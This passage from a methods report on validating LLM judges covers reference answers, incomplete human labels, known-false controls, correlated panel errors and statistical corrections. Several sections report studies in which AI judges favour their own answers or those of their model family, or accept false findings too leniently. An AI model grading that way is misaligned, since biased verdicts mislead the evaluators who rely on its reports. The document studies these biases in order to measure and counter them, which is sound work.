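*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much judges depend on a reference answer. It used 1,200 answers by six models to questions about business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. Three people labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% with no clear consensus. Five of the models then judged the answers, sometimes with a reference answer written by a person and sometimes without one.

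The researchers also knew which questions each judge had itself answered correctly. The table gives the kappa between the judge's grades and the human labels when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Questions it could answer: no reference → human reference | Questions it could not answer: no reference → human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
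| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did little better than chance on questions it could not answer. The improvement in the last column can't be due to class balance, because the judges graded the same answers with and without the reference.

The reference also has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human reference and 0.21 with a human reference that the researchers had altered to be wrong. GPT-4o's own answers worked nearly as well as human ones (0.61) once people had confirmed that they were correct. But when GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair on questions it couldn't answer, consulting its own unchecked answer lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

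These models are old, and current ones can answer many more of the questions. But unlisted findings have no reference answer, and evaluators often use judges on material that is difficult for even the strongest models. Evaluators can test for this weakness in a validation sample by asking the judge the underlying question, such as "What do the percentages in table 2 add up to?", without showing it the finding. If the judge is much less accurate on findings where it gets this question wrong, a person should judge findings of that kind instead.

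Newer tests suggest that supplying a reference may not be enough, because judges don't always follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade against the replacements. Even strong judges often failed to do so when a replacement contradicted what they had learned in training. The replacements were artificial, and the study covers only question answering. Still, a judge might reject a finding because of something it learned about the field in training, even when the paper it is given shows that the finding is correct.

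*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what judges could see on seven public benchmarks. What a judge could see mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed at least tenfold. A reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer, but for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the source. About a tenth of the source provided almost all of that benefit.

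This suggests that giving the judge the right passage helps adjudication more than using a more expensive judge. It also suggests that an expert's reference review would be a poor guide for the judge, since a paper can contain many errors that the review leaves out.

### What the human reference contains

Human labels are also incomplete, which can make a good system look very bad. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked factual errors in each section of the answers. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same sections. This made it more like a reviewer than a judge, which rules on errors already reported, but incomplete labels cause the same problem when evaluators measure a judge.

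Wherever the first annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, Cecil and Freedman asked adjudicators to rule. Medical experts did this once and professional fact-checkers did it again separately. That produced three possible references:

| Reference | Sections | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first annotators agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
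| The same, plus disputed sections decided by medical experts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus disputed sections decided by fact-checkers | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5's output was the same in all three rows. The first reference contains only six errors because annotators rarely agreed that a section was wrong. It also counts every error they all missed as correct text. An evaluator with only those labels would have concluded that nearly all of GPT-5's reports were false alarms. A single annotator caught only about one in five of the errors in the adjudicated references.

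The 90% is probably somewhat too high. Adjudicators reviewed the errors that one run of GPT-5 had reported, so the reference is more complete for that run than for any other. Cecil and Freedman repeated the search nine times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the new reports to adjudicators. Median precision fell to between 81% and 83%. Some of the extra "false alarms" are likely to be real errors that are missing from the reference because nobody had checked them.

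The adjudicators also read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before giving a final ruling. In 8% of their judgments, medical experts first saw no error and changed their minds after reading the comments. A comment can point out an error that the expert missed, but it can also persuade the expert of an error that isn't there.

Even experts don't provide a firm standard. Two medical experts ruled on 114 of the sections and agreed on 92, or 81%. Because most of the disputed sections contained errors, their chance-corrected agreement was just 0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. The medical experts and the fact-checkers agreed about 73% of the time, even though both references gave GPT-5 a precision of 90%, so two references can produce the same score without agreeing on which findings are errors.

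### Drawing a blind sample

A validation sample should contain findings that the judge accepted and findings that it rejected. Checking only the accepted ones can reveal false findings, but not valid ones that the judge rejected. Findings that the judge marked undecidable need a small sample of their own, to show whether it gives that verdict to findings that are difficult but decidable.

Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 findings and rejects 100. A simple random sample of 100 would include only about ten rejections, so it's better to have experts check 100 of the accepted findings and all 100 of the rejected ones. Say they overturn five acceptances and 20 rejections.

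The 100 accepted findings in the sample represent 900, so about 45 of the 900 are false and 855 are valid. Of the rejected findings, 80 are false and 20 are valid. The judge's sensitivity is 855 out of 875, or 98%, and its specificity is 80 out of 125, or 64%. An evaluator who forgot the weighting would get 83% and 94%, and would think the judge was strict when it is lenient. Evaluators need the correct rates to adjust the published false-finding rate for the judge's errors.

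The experts should work from the source, with the same definitions of valid, false and undecidable as the judge. Evaluators should give them accepted and rejected findings in mixed order, without the judge's verdict, its reasoning or the name of the tested model. After recording a first ruling, experts can read the judge's evidence and revise their ruling, as long as evaluators keep both versions. Experts can then correct an oversight, and evaluators can still see how much the judge's evidence influenced the result.

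At least two experts should rule on each finding independently, because their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the judge. Han and colleagues found an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80 between people who graded answers against a supplied correct answer. Experts ruling on unlisted findings have no such answer and will probably agree less. If two experts agree on only 80% of findings, a judge that agrees with one of them on 80% may be as good as the other expert.

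### Adding findings that are known to be false

Most tested models produce few false findings, so a sample checked by humans may contain too few to measure the judge's specificity well. Evaluators can add known-false controls, which are fabricated findings mixed in with the models' own. The judge should reject these controls, and evaluators remove them before calculating any published rate.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, used two kinds of controls to test a judge that ruled on AI reviews of code. The easy kind referred to things that didn't exist, such as nonexistent identifiers. Kwon designed these at three levels of difficulty, but the judge rejected all 206, so they showed only that it could catch crude inventions.

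Kwon made the harder controls from real findings that the judge had accepted. In each, Kwon either changed one detail, such as a quantity or the location of a defect, or described the correct version of the code as the faulty one. The judge rejected all 12. It also accepted 11 of 12 unaltered findings and abstained on the other, so it wasn't rejecting everything. Kwon had predicted that it would catch only 40% to 75% of the altered findings.

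However, six of the 12 altered findings stated that the code was correct. A judge could reject those without opening the file, because a finding is supposed to report a defect. Only the other six test whether the judge read the code. Kwon also wrote the controls alone, so they may reflect one person's idea of a plausible mistake.

Other cues can reveal which findings are controls. Kwon discarded a first version because its labels and alternating order showed which findings were altered. Controls need the same format, length and labels as real findings, and the two should be mixed in random order.

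The unaltered originals are as important as the controls. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in records of a simulated customer-support agent and compared each faulty record with the clean one it came from. A small judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty records, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones. The flag rate on faulty records minus the rate on the matching clean records was −0.01, so the judge could not tell them apart. In adjudication, the equivalent is the share of altered findings that the judge rejects minus the share of their originals that it rejects.

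Controls can't replace the human sample, because a tested model's false findings are often subtler than those an evaluator would invent. A judge's specificity is therefore likely to be higher on controls than on the model's actual findings.

### What a perfect score proves

The judge's 12 out of 12 is compatible with a fairly high error rate. The rule of three, which gave the 12% limit for Selvam and Ghosh's 25 audited cases, applies here too. It comes from the equation below, where *n* is the number of controls, all of them rejected, and *p* is the share of such controls that the judge would wrongly accept:

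*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Checks without a single error | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

So a judge that misses more than a fifth of these controls could still get 12 out of 12, and the six that required reading the code are even weaker evidence. Mohammadi reports an upper limit of 3.6% for a larger judge that flagged none of the 100 clean records. This is slightly above the table's 3.0% because Mohammadi uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.

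Kwon also had a second model recheck 40 of the judge's verdicts, and it agreed with all 40. Even if the 40 were a random sample, the two models could still disagree on about 7% of all verdicts, so the sample is too small to confirm error rates of 1% or less, as Kwon was trying to do. It included no rejections of findings from Kwon's own review system, so Kwon describes the judge's rejections as unverified. The recheck also can't rule out mistakes that both models make.

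When experts find errors, evaluators can use a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works well in small samples. If experts overturn five of 100 acceptances, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Halving its width requires roughly four times as many findings.

Both calculations assume that the findings are independent. Ten findings about one paper may all depend on the same misreading, so they contain less information than ten findings about ten papers. Kwon ran each of eight code samples three times, and one comparison between review methods looked significant at *p* = 0.017 when all 24 runs counted as independent. Treating each code sample as one unit raised *p* to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zubeldia and colleagues account for this dependence by resampling whole papers when they calculate intervals.

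Votes from several judges on one finding aren't independent either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by giving five small models two different prompts each, and had every judge choose the better of two answers. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs from one category and tested whether the judges preferred one side. Counting all 1,000 votes separately gave a significant result in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

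### When voting helps

Majority voting reduces errors when judges make their mistakes independently. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority of independent voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time.

When independent judges are each more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. For example, on deceptive findings where each of three such judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. If all three judges make the same mistakes, the vote is as accurate as a single judge.

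Real judges share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulation in which the judges made errors independently predicted about 94% for the panel.

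All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 items where they all gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But a unanimous panel was clearly much less reliable than nine independent judges would be.

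A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

For Kohli's nine judges, the correlation *ρ* was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. Giving the better judges more weight didn't solve the problem.

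Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges with this correlation and an 8% error rate each would both be wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

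Choosing judges from different developers may reduce any favouritism towards one developer's models, but it didn't make their errors independent here. Frontier judges from different developers shared about as many mistakes as three Gemini models did. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right on only 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different developers. The effective number measures how much independent information a panel has, so evaluators can't use it to tell which panel is most accurate.

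Asking one judge several times can remove random errors, and it slightly raised accuracy in the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues. But repetition doesn't help when a judge consistently overlooks something. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking the majority of three samples. One fault planted in that study was an invented promise to the customer, worded in one of four ways. In single runs, the judge caught every case with one wording but only one of the 42 cases with the other three. Majority voting did no better.

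Evaluators should validate a panel as a single judge by comparing its final verdicts with the experts' rulings. They should choose the voting rule using a small set of findings that experts have already settled, then apply it to the rest. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four voting rules in this way, and it chose a simple majority on each of eight sets of human-checked factual claims.

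## When the judge and the tested model come from the same family

A few developers make most of the strongest AI models, so a judge often comes from the same developer as a model it judges. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed papers and also sat on the panel that ruled on general flags, including its own. A model family is a group of models from one developer or model line. If a judge treats findings from its own family more leniently, that family's published false-finding rate will be too low. The same-family effect is the difference in verdicts that comes from this shared origin.

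### How a shared origin can distort a verdict

A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because their wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from closely related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this in four families of open models. On average, the judges gave each token in an answer from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and they tended to prefer the answers they found more probable. Controlling for this probability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because an answer can be both more predictable and better.

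Changing the wording is a more direct test. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two competing models' answers in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B's preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

A judge can also repeat the tested model's mistakes even when it has no bias toward that model's wording. Suppose the tested model has learned the false rule that a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, requires groups of equal size, and so reports a sound analysis as an error. A judge trained on similar data may apply the same rule and confirm the finding. Both models may also overlook the footnote that explains table 2.

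Using a judge from another developer helps less with shared mistakes than with familiar wording. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different families make many of the same mistakes.

Self-preference, where a judge favours its own output, is different from family preference, where it favours the output of other models in its family. Using GPT-5.4 to judge the findings of GPT-5.5 rules out self-preference but not family preference.

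### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of its own family's findings and 75% of other families' findings. The 15-point gap may reflect bias, or the judge's family may report better findings. If the other judges accept 88% of that family's findings, only 2 points of the gap remain unexplained.

Awuni and colleagues show how large this mistake can be. Their judges compared answers from two families at a time, in both orders. A family's support is the share of comparisons it won, with a tie counting as half a win. A verdict that flipped when the answers were swapped counted as a tie. The raw difference is between the second and third columns of the table, and the paired difference is between the second and fourth.

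| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's average support for other families | Other judges' average support for it | Raw difference | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

With the answers held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The raw difference makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look impartial because it also reflects the quality of the answers. The whole panel rated Qwen's answers the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

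For adjudication, the paired estimate works on one finding at a time. Each verdict counts as 1 if the judge accepts the finding and 0 if it rejects it:

*Δ = matching judge's verdict − mean of the other judges' verdicts on the same finding*

If the matching judge accepts a finding that only one of two other judges accepts, Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average of Δ over all findings estimates the same-family effect. The quality of the findings cancels out because every judge ruled on the same findings.

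General leniency does not cancel out in the same way. A judge that accepts more of every model's findings, including those from its own family, will have a positive Δ without any favouritism. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the same difference calculated over all the tested models' findings. Averaging Δ across families also removes most of the effect, because one judge's leniency makes the other judges look strict by comparison.

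The estimate also requires several other judges. In a contest that Chen and colleagues ran between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 52.3% of the time and the Llama judge preferred them 50.0% of the time. Three strong models from other families, voting together, preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so the Qwen judge if anything underrated them. Comparing the Qwen judge with the Llama judge alone would have made it appear to favour its own answers by 2.3 points.

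Even a well-measured Δ doesn't show which judge is right. If models in the tested model's family have learned an obscure fact that other models haven't, the judge from that family may correctly accept findings that the other judges reject. Only expert rulings can distinguish this from favouritism.

### Evidence from judgments of quality

Several studies find a clear effect when judges decide how good an answer is. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers then fitted an equation that treats the human score as the measure of quality:

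*judge's score = judge's general leniency + b × human score + self-bias + family bias + error*

Here *b* is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family-bias term only when a relative did, so the equation can separate the two. (The full version also allows for differences between scoring criteria.)

GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The biases were small, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of about 0.02 can change which of two models comes out ahead. If a judge gives higher scores for a style that people don't care about, and its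 own answers have that style, the method wrongly counts this as self-bias.

More recent models show a larger effect when they rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 clinical questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges ranked their own answers higher in this way, by amounts from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

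How often a judge ranks its own answers above competing ones is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but other judges also ranked them highly, and its bias was 0.97 positions. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but it still placed them higher than other judges did.

The bias did not depend on the judge knowing which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judge the models' names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Hiding the tested model's name is still sensible, but the text itself can still bias the judge.

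Ansari and colleagues also report that judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each answer's own author, so it doesn't separate self-preference from family preference. Combining the two published averages allows a rough separation. Let *s* be how many positions higher the author ranks an answer than the six judges from other families do, and *f* the same for the author's sibling.

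- The 1.22 compares the author with seven judges, one of which is the sibling, so *s − f/7 = 1.22*.
- The 1.27 averages the author and the sibling, so *(s + f)/2 = 1.27*.

Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 positions for the author and 1.2 for the sibling. This assumes the family average weights both judges equally, and a proper test would need more models per family. If the estimate is roughly right, replacing a judge with its sibling removes very little of the bias.

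The bias was smaller in simulated doctor-patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers for either task, so it isn't known whether the authors or the outside judges ranked them more accurately.

Awuni and colleagues provide cleaner evidence of family preference because no judge in their study saw its own output. Across 9,312 judgments, judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did, with an average of 6.7 points. On the 248 comparisons where two people had agreed on the better answer, adding their verdict to the analysis did not shrink the effect. Swapping the order of the answers flipped 55% of the judges' verdicts. The study counted these as ties, so the 6.7 points may understate the preference. The models are several generations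 old.

A judge's preference for models from its own family isn't always large, even in judgments of quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used judges from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to choose the more constructive of two pieces of feedback on a story. It found only minor family preferences, and taking a majority vote reduced them further.

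### Evidence from checks against a source

Two studies in which judges looked for specific errors found much less. Selvam and Ghosh planted falsehoods in source passages and used the same three models to write the answers and to check them. The table shows how often each judge flagged an answer that repeated the planted falsehood.

| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.4 | Answers by Grok 4.3 | Answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
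|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

A judge that favoured its own model would flag fewer errors in that model's answers, which here would make the paired difference negative. The average difference was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7, so judges caught the planted falsehood in their own model's answers about as often as other judges did.

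Almost all of the models' apparent favouritism or harshness towards their own answers disappears after adjusting for how strict each judge is in general. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 flagged their own answers almost 4 points less often than the other judges did, and Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged its own 6 points more often. But the bottom row of the table shows that Gemini was the strictest judge of everyone's answers. Subtracting each judge's general strictness, calculated from the table, leaves differences of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 points.

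Among answers that avoided the planted falsehood, judges flagged those written by their own model 4.3 points less often (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). The gap disappeared when Selvam and Ghosh excluded refusals, off-task answers and answers that reported conflicting evidence, so it came from answers where judges can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error. Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to their narrow scoring rather than to leniency.

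That reading may be too generous, because their human audit found that most flags on such answers were correct. A judge that raises fewer of them may be missing real errors in its own model's work. This matters for adjudication because the gap concerns errors other than the planted falsehoods, and those correspond to findings the answer key does not list. The reassuring result covers only the planted falsehoods, which correspond to errors on the key.

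Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether the judges that decided if a review had caught a planted error favoured reviews from their own model family. Eight of the twelve reviewing systems each used models from a single family. For each of these, they took the detection rate according to the same-family judge and subtracted the average rate according to the other two judges. Favouritism would make the result positive. The mean was −1.37 points on the astrophysics papers (95% interval −2.41 to −0.39) and −0.17 points on the machine-learning papers (−0.97 to +0.66). Correcting for the judges' general leniency barely changed either figure.

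They also looked at the decisions where one judge disagreed with the other two. If judges favoured models from their own family, then when only one judge credited a detection, that judge should be from the reviewer's family more than a third of the time. That was true in 17% of such cases in astrophysics and 24% in machine learning.

The judges in this test were different models from the reviewers but came from the same families, while Selvam and Ghosh's judges checked their own answers. Together, the two studies found no family preference or self-preference in how well judges detected planted errors.

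But Zubeldia and colleagues tested only matching, where it can do little harm if the judge and the reviewer share a false belief or overlook the same footnote. When a judge rules on an unlisted finding, either mistake can lead to a wrong verdict. The panel that ruled on flags from clean papers had no such test, although the released logs would allow one. The result might be imprecise, because that panel rejected few general flags from the leading systems.

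### Does the task explain the difference?

It seems plausible that judges are fairer when they have something definite to check. Most models in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries, which a judge can compare with the original text. Selvam and Ghosh cite an earlier study that found no significant self-preference when models judged answers based on source passages.

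But asking about facts is not enough to remove the bias. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the scores by criterion, the self-bias of the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was higher than usual on "logical correctness", which included factual accuracy. Mistral Large's was higher than usual on faithfulness to the material it had received. Another possible explanation for the difference between summaries and open-ended questions is that the summarisation prompts came from older datasets, and the judges may have learned in training which answers to prefer.

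The form of the verdict probably matters as well. When several answers are about equally good, a slight preference can move one of them up several places. In the ranking study by Ansari and colleagues, five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so many of the judges' choices must have been close. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A yes-or-no verdict, by contrast, changes only if the finding is near the judge's borderline.

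More capable judges are not necessarily fairer. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference fell with size among Qwen2.5 models, from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points at 14 billion. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, had the largest bias in the medical rankings.

Adjudication includes tasks with a definite answer, such as checking a sum, and tasks that require interpretation, such as deciding whether a sample is too small. A same-family effect is most likely in findings that depend on interpretation. Evaluators should calculate the paired difference separately for each type of finding, because a single average could hide a large effect on a small group of findings.

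### What the safeguards can do

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family with no model in the test. This removes direct favouritism, but the judge may still share mistakes with models from other families. Finding such a judge is difficult when the test covers every leading developer, because the remaining judges may be much weaker.

The same judge or panel should score all the tested models. If each model had a different judge from outside its family, the scores would be harder to compare, because some judges are stricter than others. In the matching panel of Zubeldia and colleagues, the most and least generous judges differed by about 3 points on the same reviews, which is more than the average family effect in either field.

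A panel of judges from different model families limits the effect of any one judge's bias. With three judges and a majority vote, the judge from the tested model's family decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. Suppose the other two split on 20 of 100 findings. If family preference leads the third judge to accept 14 of those 20 instead of 10, the false-finding rate falls by 4 percentage points. The same preference would have less effect in matching, where judges split less often.

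Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge came from the same family as one of the two competing models, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across all four families. Favouritism does not explain all of these differences, since removing any judge from the balanced panel also changed some close results.

A panel of judges from several model families can still depend heavily on one of them. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests that could put children at risk. Three of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5. The final score gives Claude's verdict a weight of 70%, GPT's 25% and Gemini's 5%, and a response fails if it scores 1.7 or above.

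With these weights, a score of 2 from Claude fails a response even if both other judges give it 1, because 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.7. If Claude gives 1 and the others give 2, the total is 1.3 and the response passes. Claude's score therefore decides the result whenever the judges split between 1 and 2, including on its own responses and those of Claude Fable 5, a model from the same family.

Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, 58.0%. Claude Fable 5 may well be safer, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from favouritism alone. The researchers also chose the weights to match human labels as closely as possible, and the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. But overall agreement can hide errors that favour one family. Comparing the panel's judgments with people's, separately for Claude's responses and for other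 models' responses, would check for such errors.

Another safeguard is to remove one family's judge at a time and recalculate the results. Zubeldia and colleagues did this for matching, and the same three systems ranked highest in astrophysics whichever judge they removed, but the margins were less stable. In the worst case, SKEPTHICAL's detection rate fell from 70.6% to 63.3%, and its lead over the best single model shrank from 9.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

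Part of that drop comes from the rule for ties. With two judges left, the strict recalculation credits a detection only if both accept it, which can lower a system's rate but never raise it. When one vote was enough, SKEPTHICAL's rate stayed within 1.7 points of the original. Evaluators should therefore publish the results under both rules. This check is especially useful for a system like SKEPTHICAL, which contains models from all three judges' families, so no unrelated judge is available for a paired estimate.

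Selvam and Ghosh recommend publishing the full judge-by-model table, which lets readers make these comparisons themselves. For adjudication, each cell should show how many findings the judge accepted, rejected and called undecidable, because a judge can also favor a model from its own family by calling that model's findings undecidable instead of rejecting them. A separate table for each type of finding would be even better.

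It may also help to have a model from an unrelated family restate every finding in the same plain style before it goes to the judge. Chen and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests this would weaken any preference for familiar wording. Someone should check a sample of the restated findings, because a small change of wording can make a true finding false.

None of these safeguards can detect a preference that all the judges share, a limit that Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge for their own test. If every judge is too easily convinced by long, confident findings, the paired difference will be zero, and removing any one judge will change nothing. Such preferences could be as large as the ones these methods detect. In the medical rankings, an answer twice as long as another placed 1.31 positions higher on average, slightly more than the advantage judges gave their own answers. Some of the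 longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, but comparing the judges with one another can't show how many did. Evaluators need experts to rule on a blind sample of each tested model's findings to see whether the judges' mistakes favour some models more than others.

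## How judge errors change the reported rates

The published false-finding rate falls when the judge accepts a false finding and rises when it rejects a valid one. These effects rarely cancel out, but evaluators who have measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for the net effect.

Suppose a model reports 200 findings about a set of papers. Of these, 120 match the answer key, and the other 80 go to the judge. In truth, 30 of the 80 are valid and 50 are false. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90, so it accepts 27 of the valid findings and rejects 3. Its specificity is 0.80, so it rejects 40 of the false findings and accepts 10. In total, it accepts 37 and rejects 43.

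| Method | Findings counted as false | False-finding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every unlisted finding as false | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Use the judge's verdicts | 43 of 200 | 21.5% |
| Truth | 50 of 200 | 25% |

Adjudication gives a rate much closer to the true rate than strict scoring does. It still makes the model look 3.5 percentage points better than it is, because the judge wrongly accepts ten findings and wrongly rejects only three.

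### Reversing the errors

The same arithmetic works for any judge. Let *θ* be the share of unlisted findings that are truly valid, *q₁* the judge's sensitivity and *q₀* its specificity. The share of unlisted findings that the judge accepts, *p*, is on average

*p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)*

Here *θq₁* is the share of findings that are valid and accepted, and *(1 − θ)(1 − q₀)* is the share that are false but accepted. In the example, the judge accepts a share of 0.375 × 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.4625, or 37 of 80 findings.

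Evaluators know *p* and want *θ*. Multiplying out the brackets gives *p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)*, and solving for *θ* gives

*θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. In the example, it gives (0.4625 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.375. So 30 of the 80 findings are valid, 50 are false, and the corrected false-finding rate is 25%.

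The correction applies only to the 80 findings that the judge ruled on. An evaluator who applied it to all 200 findings, counting 157 as accepted, would get a false-finding rate of 16.4%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected rate.

This judge makes a model look better than it is when fewer than two-thirds of the model's unlisted findings are valid, because it then accepts too many of them. When more than two-thirds are valid, it accepts too few, and the model looks worse than it is. The general threshold is *(1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁)*. Suppose another model also has 80 unlisted findings, but 60 are valid. The judge accepts 54 of those and 4 of the 20 false ones, so the model's adjudicated rate is 11%, while its true rate is 10%. The two models' true rates differ by 15 points, but their adjudicated rates differ by only 10.5.

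A judge's errors therefore make models look more alike than they are, as long as the error rates are the same for every model. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by *q₀ + q₁ − 1*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. For this judge, *J* is 0.70. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flips a coin, in which case the correction can't be used because it would divide by zero.

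### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice, evaluators can only estimate *q₀* and *q₁*. Suppose experts identified 40 false findings and the judge had rejected 32 of them. Its estimated specificity is 0.80, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.65 to 0.90. Using the ends of that interval in the correction gives false-finding rates of about 32% and 22%, respectively. The correction removes a bias of 3.5 percentage points but leaves a range about 10 points wide.

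If the judge in the example had rejected 12 out of 12, as Kwon's did, the corrected rate could be between 19% and 27%, because Kwon puts the lower bound on specificity at 75%.

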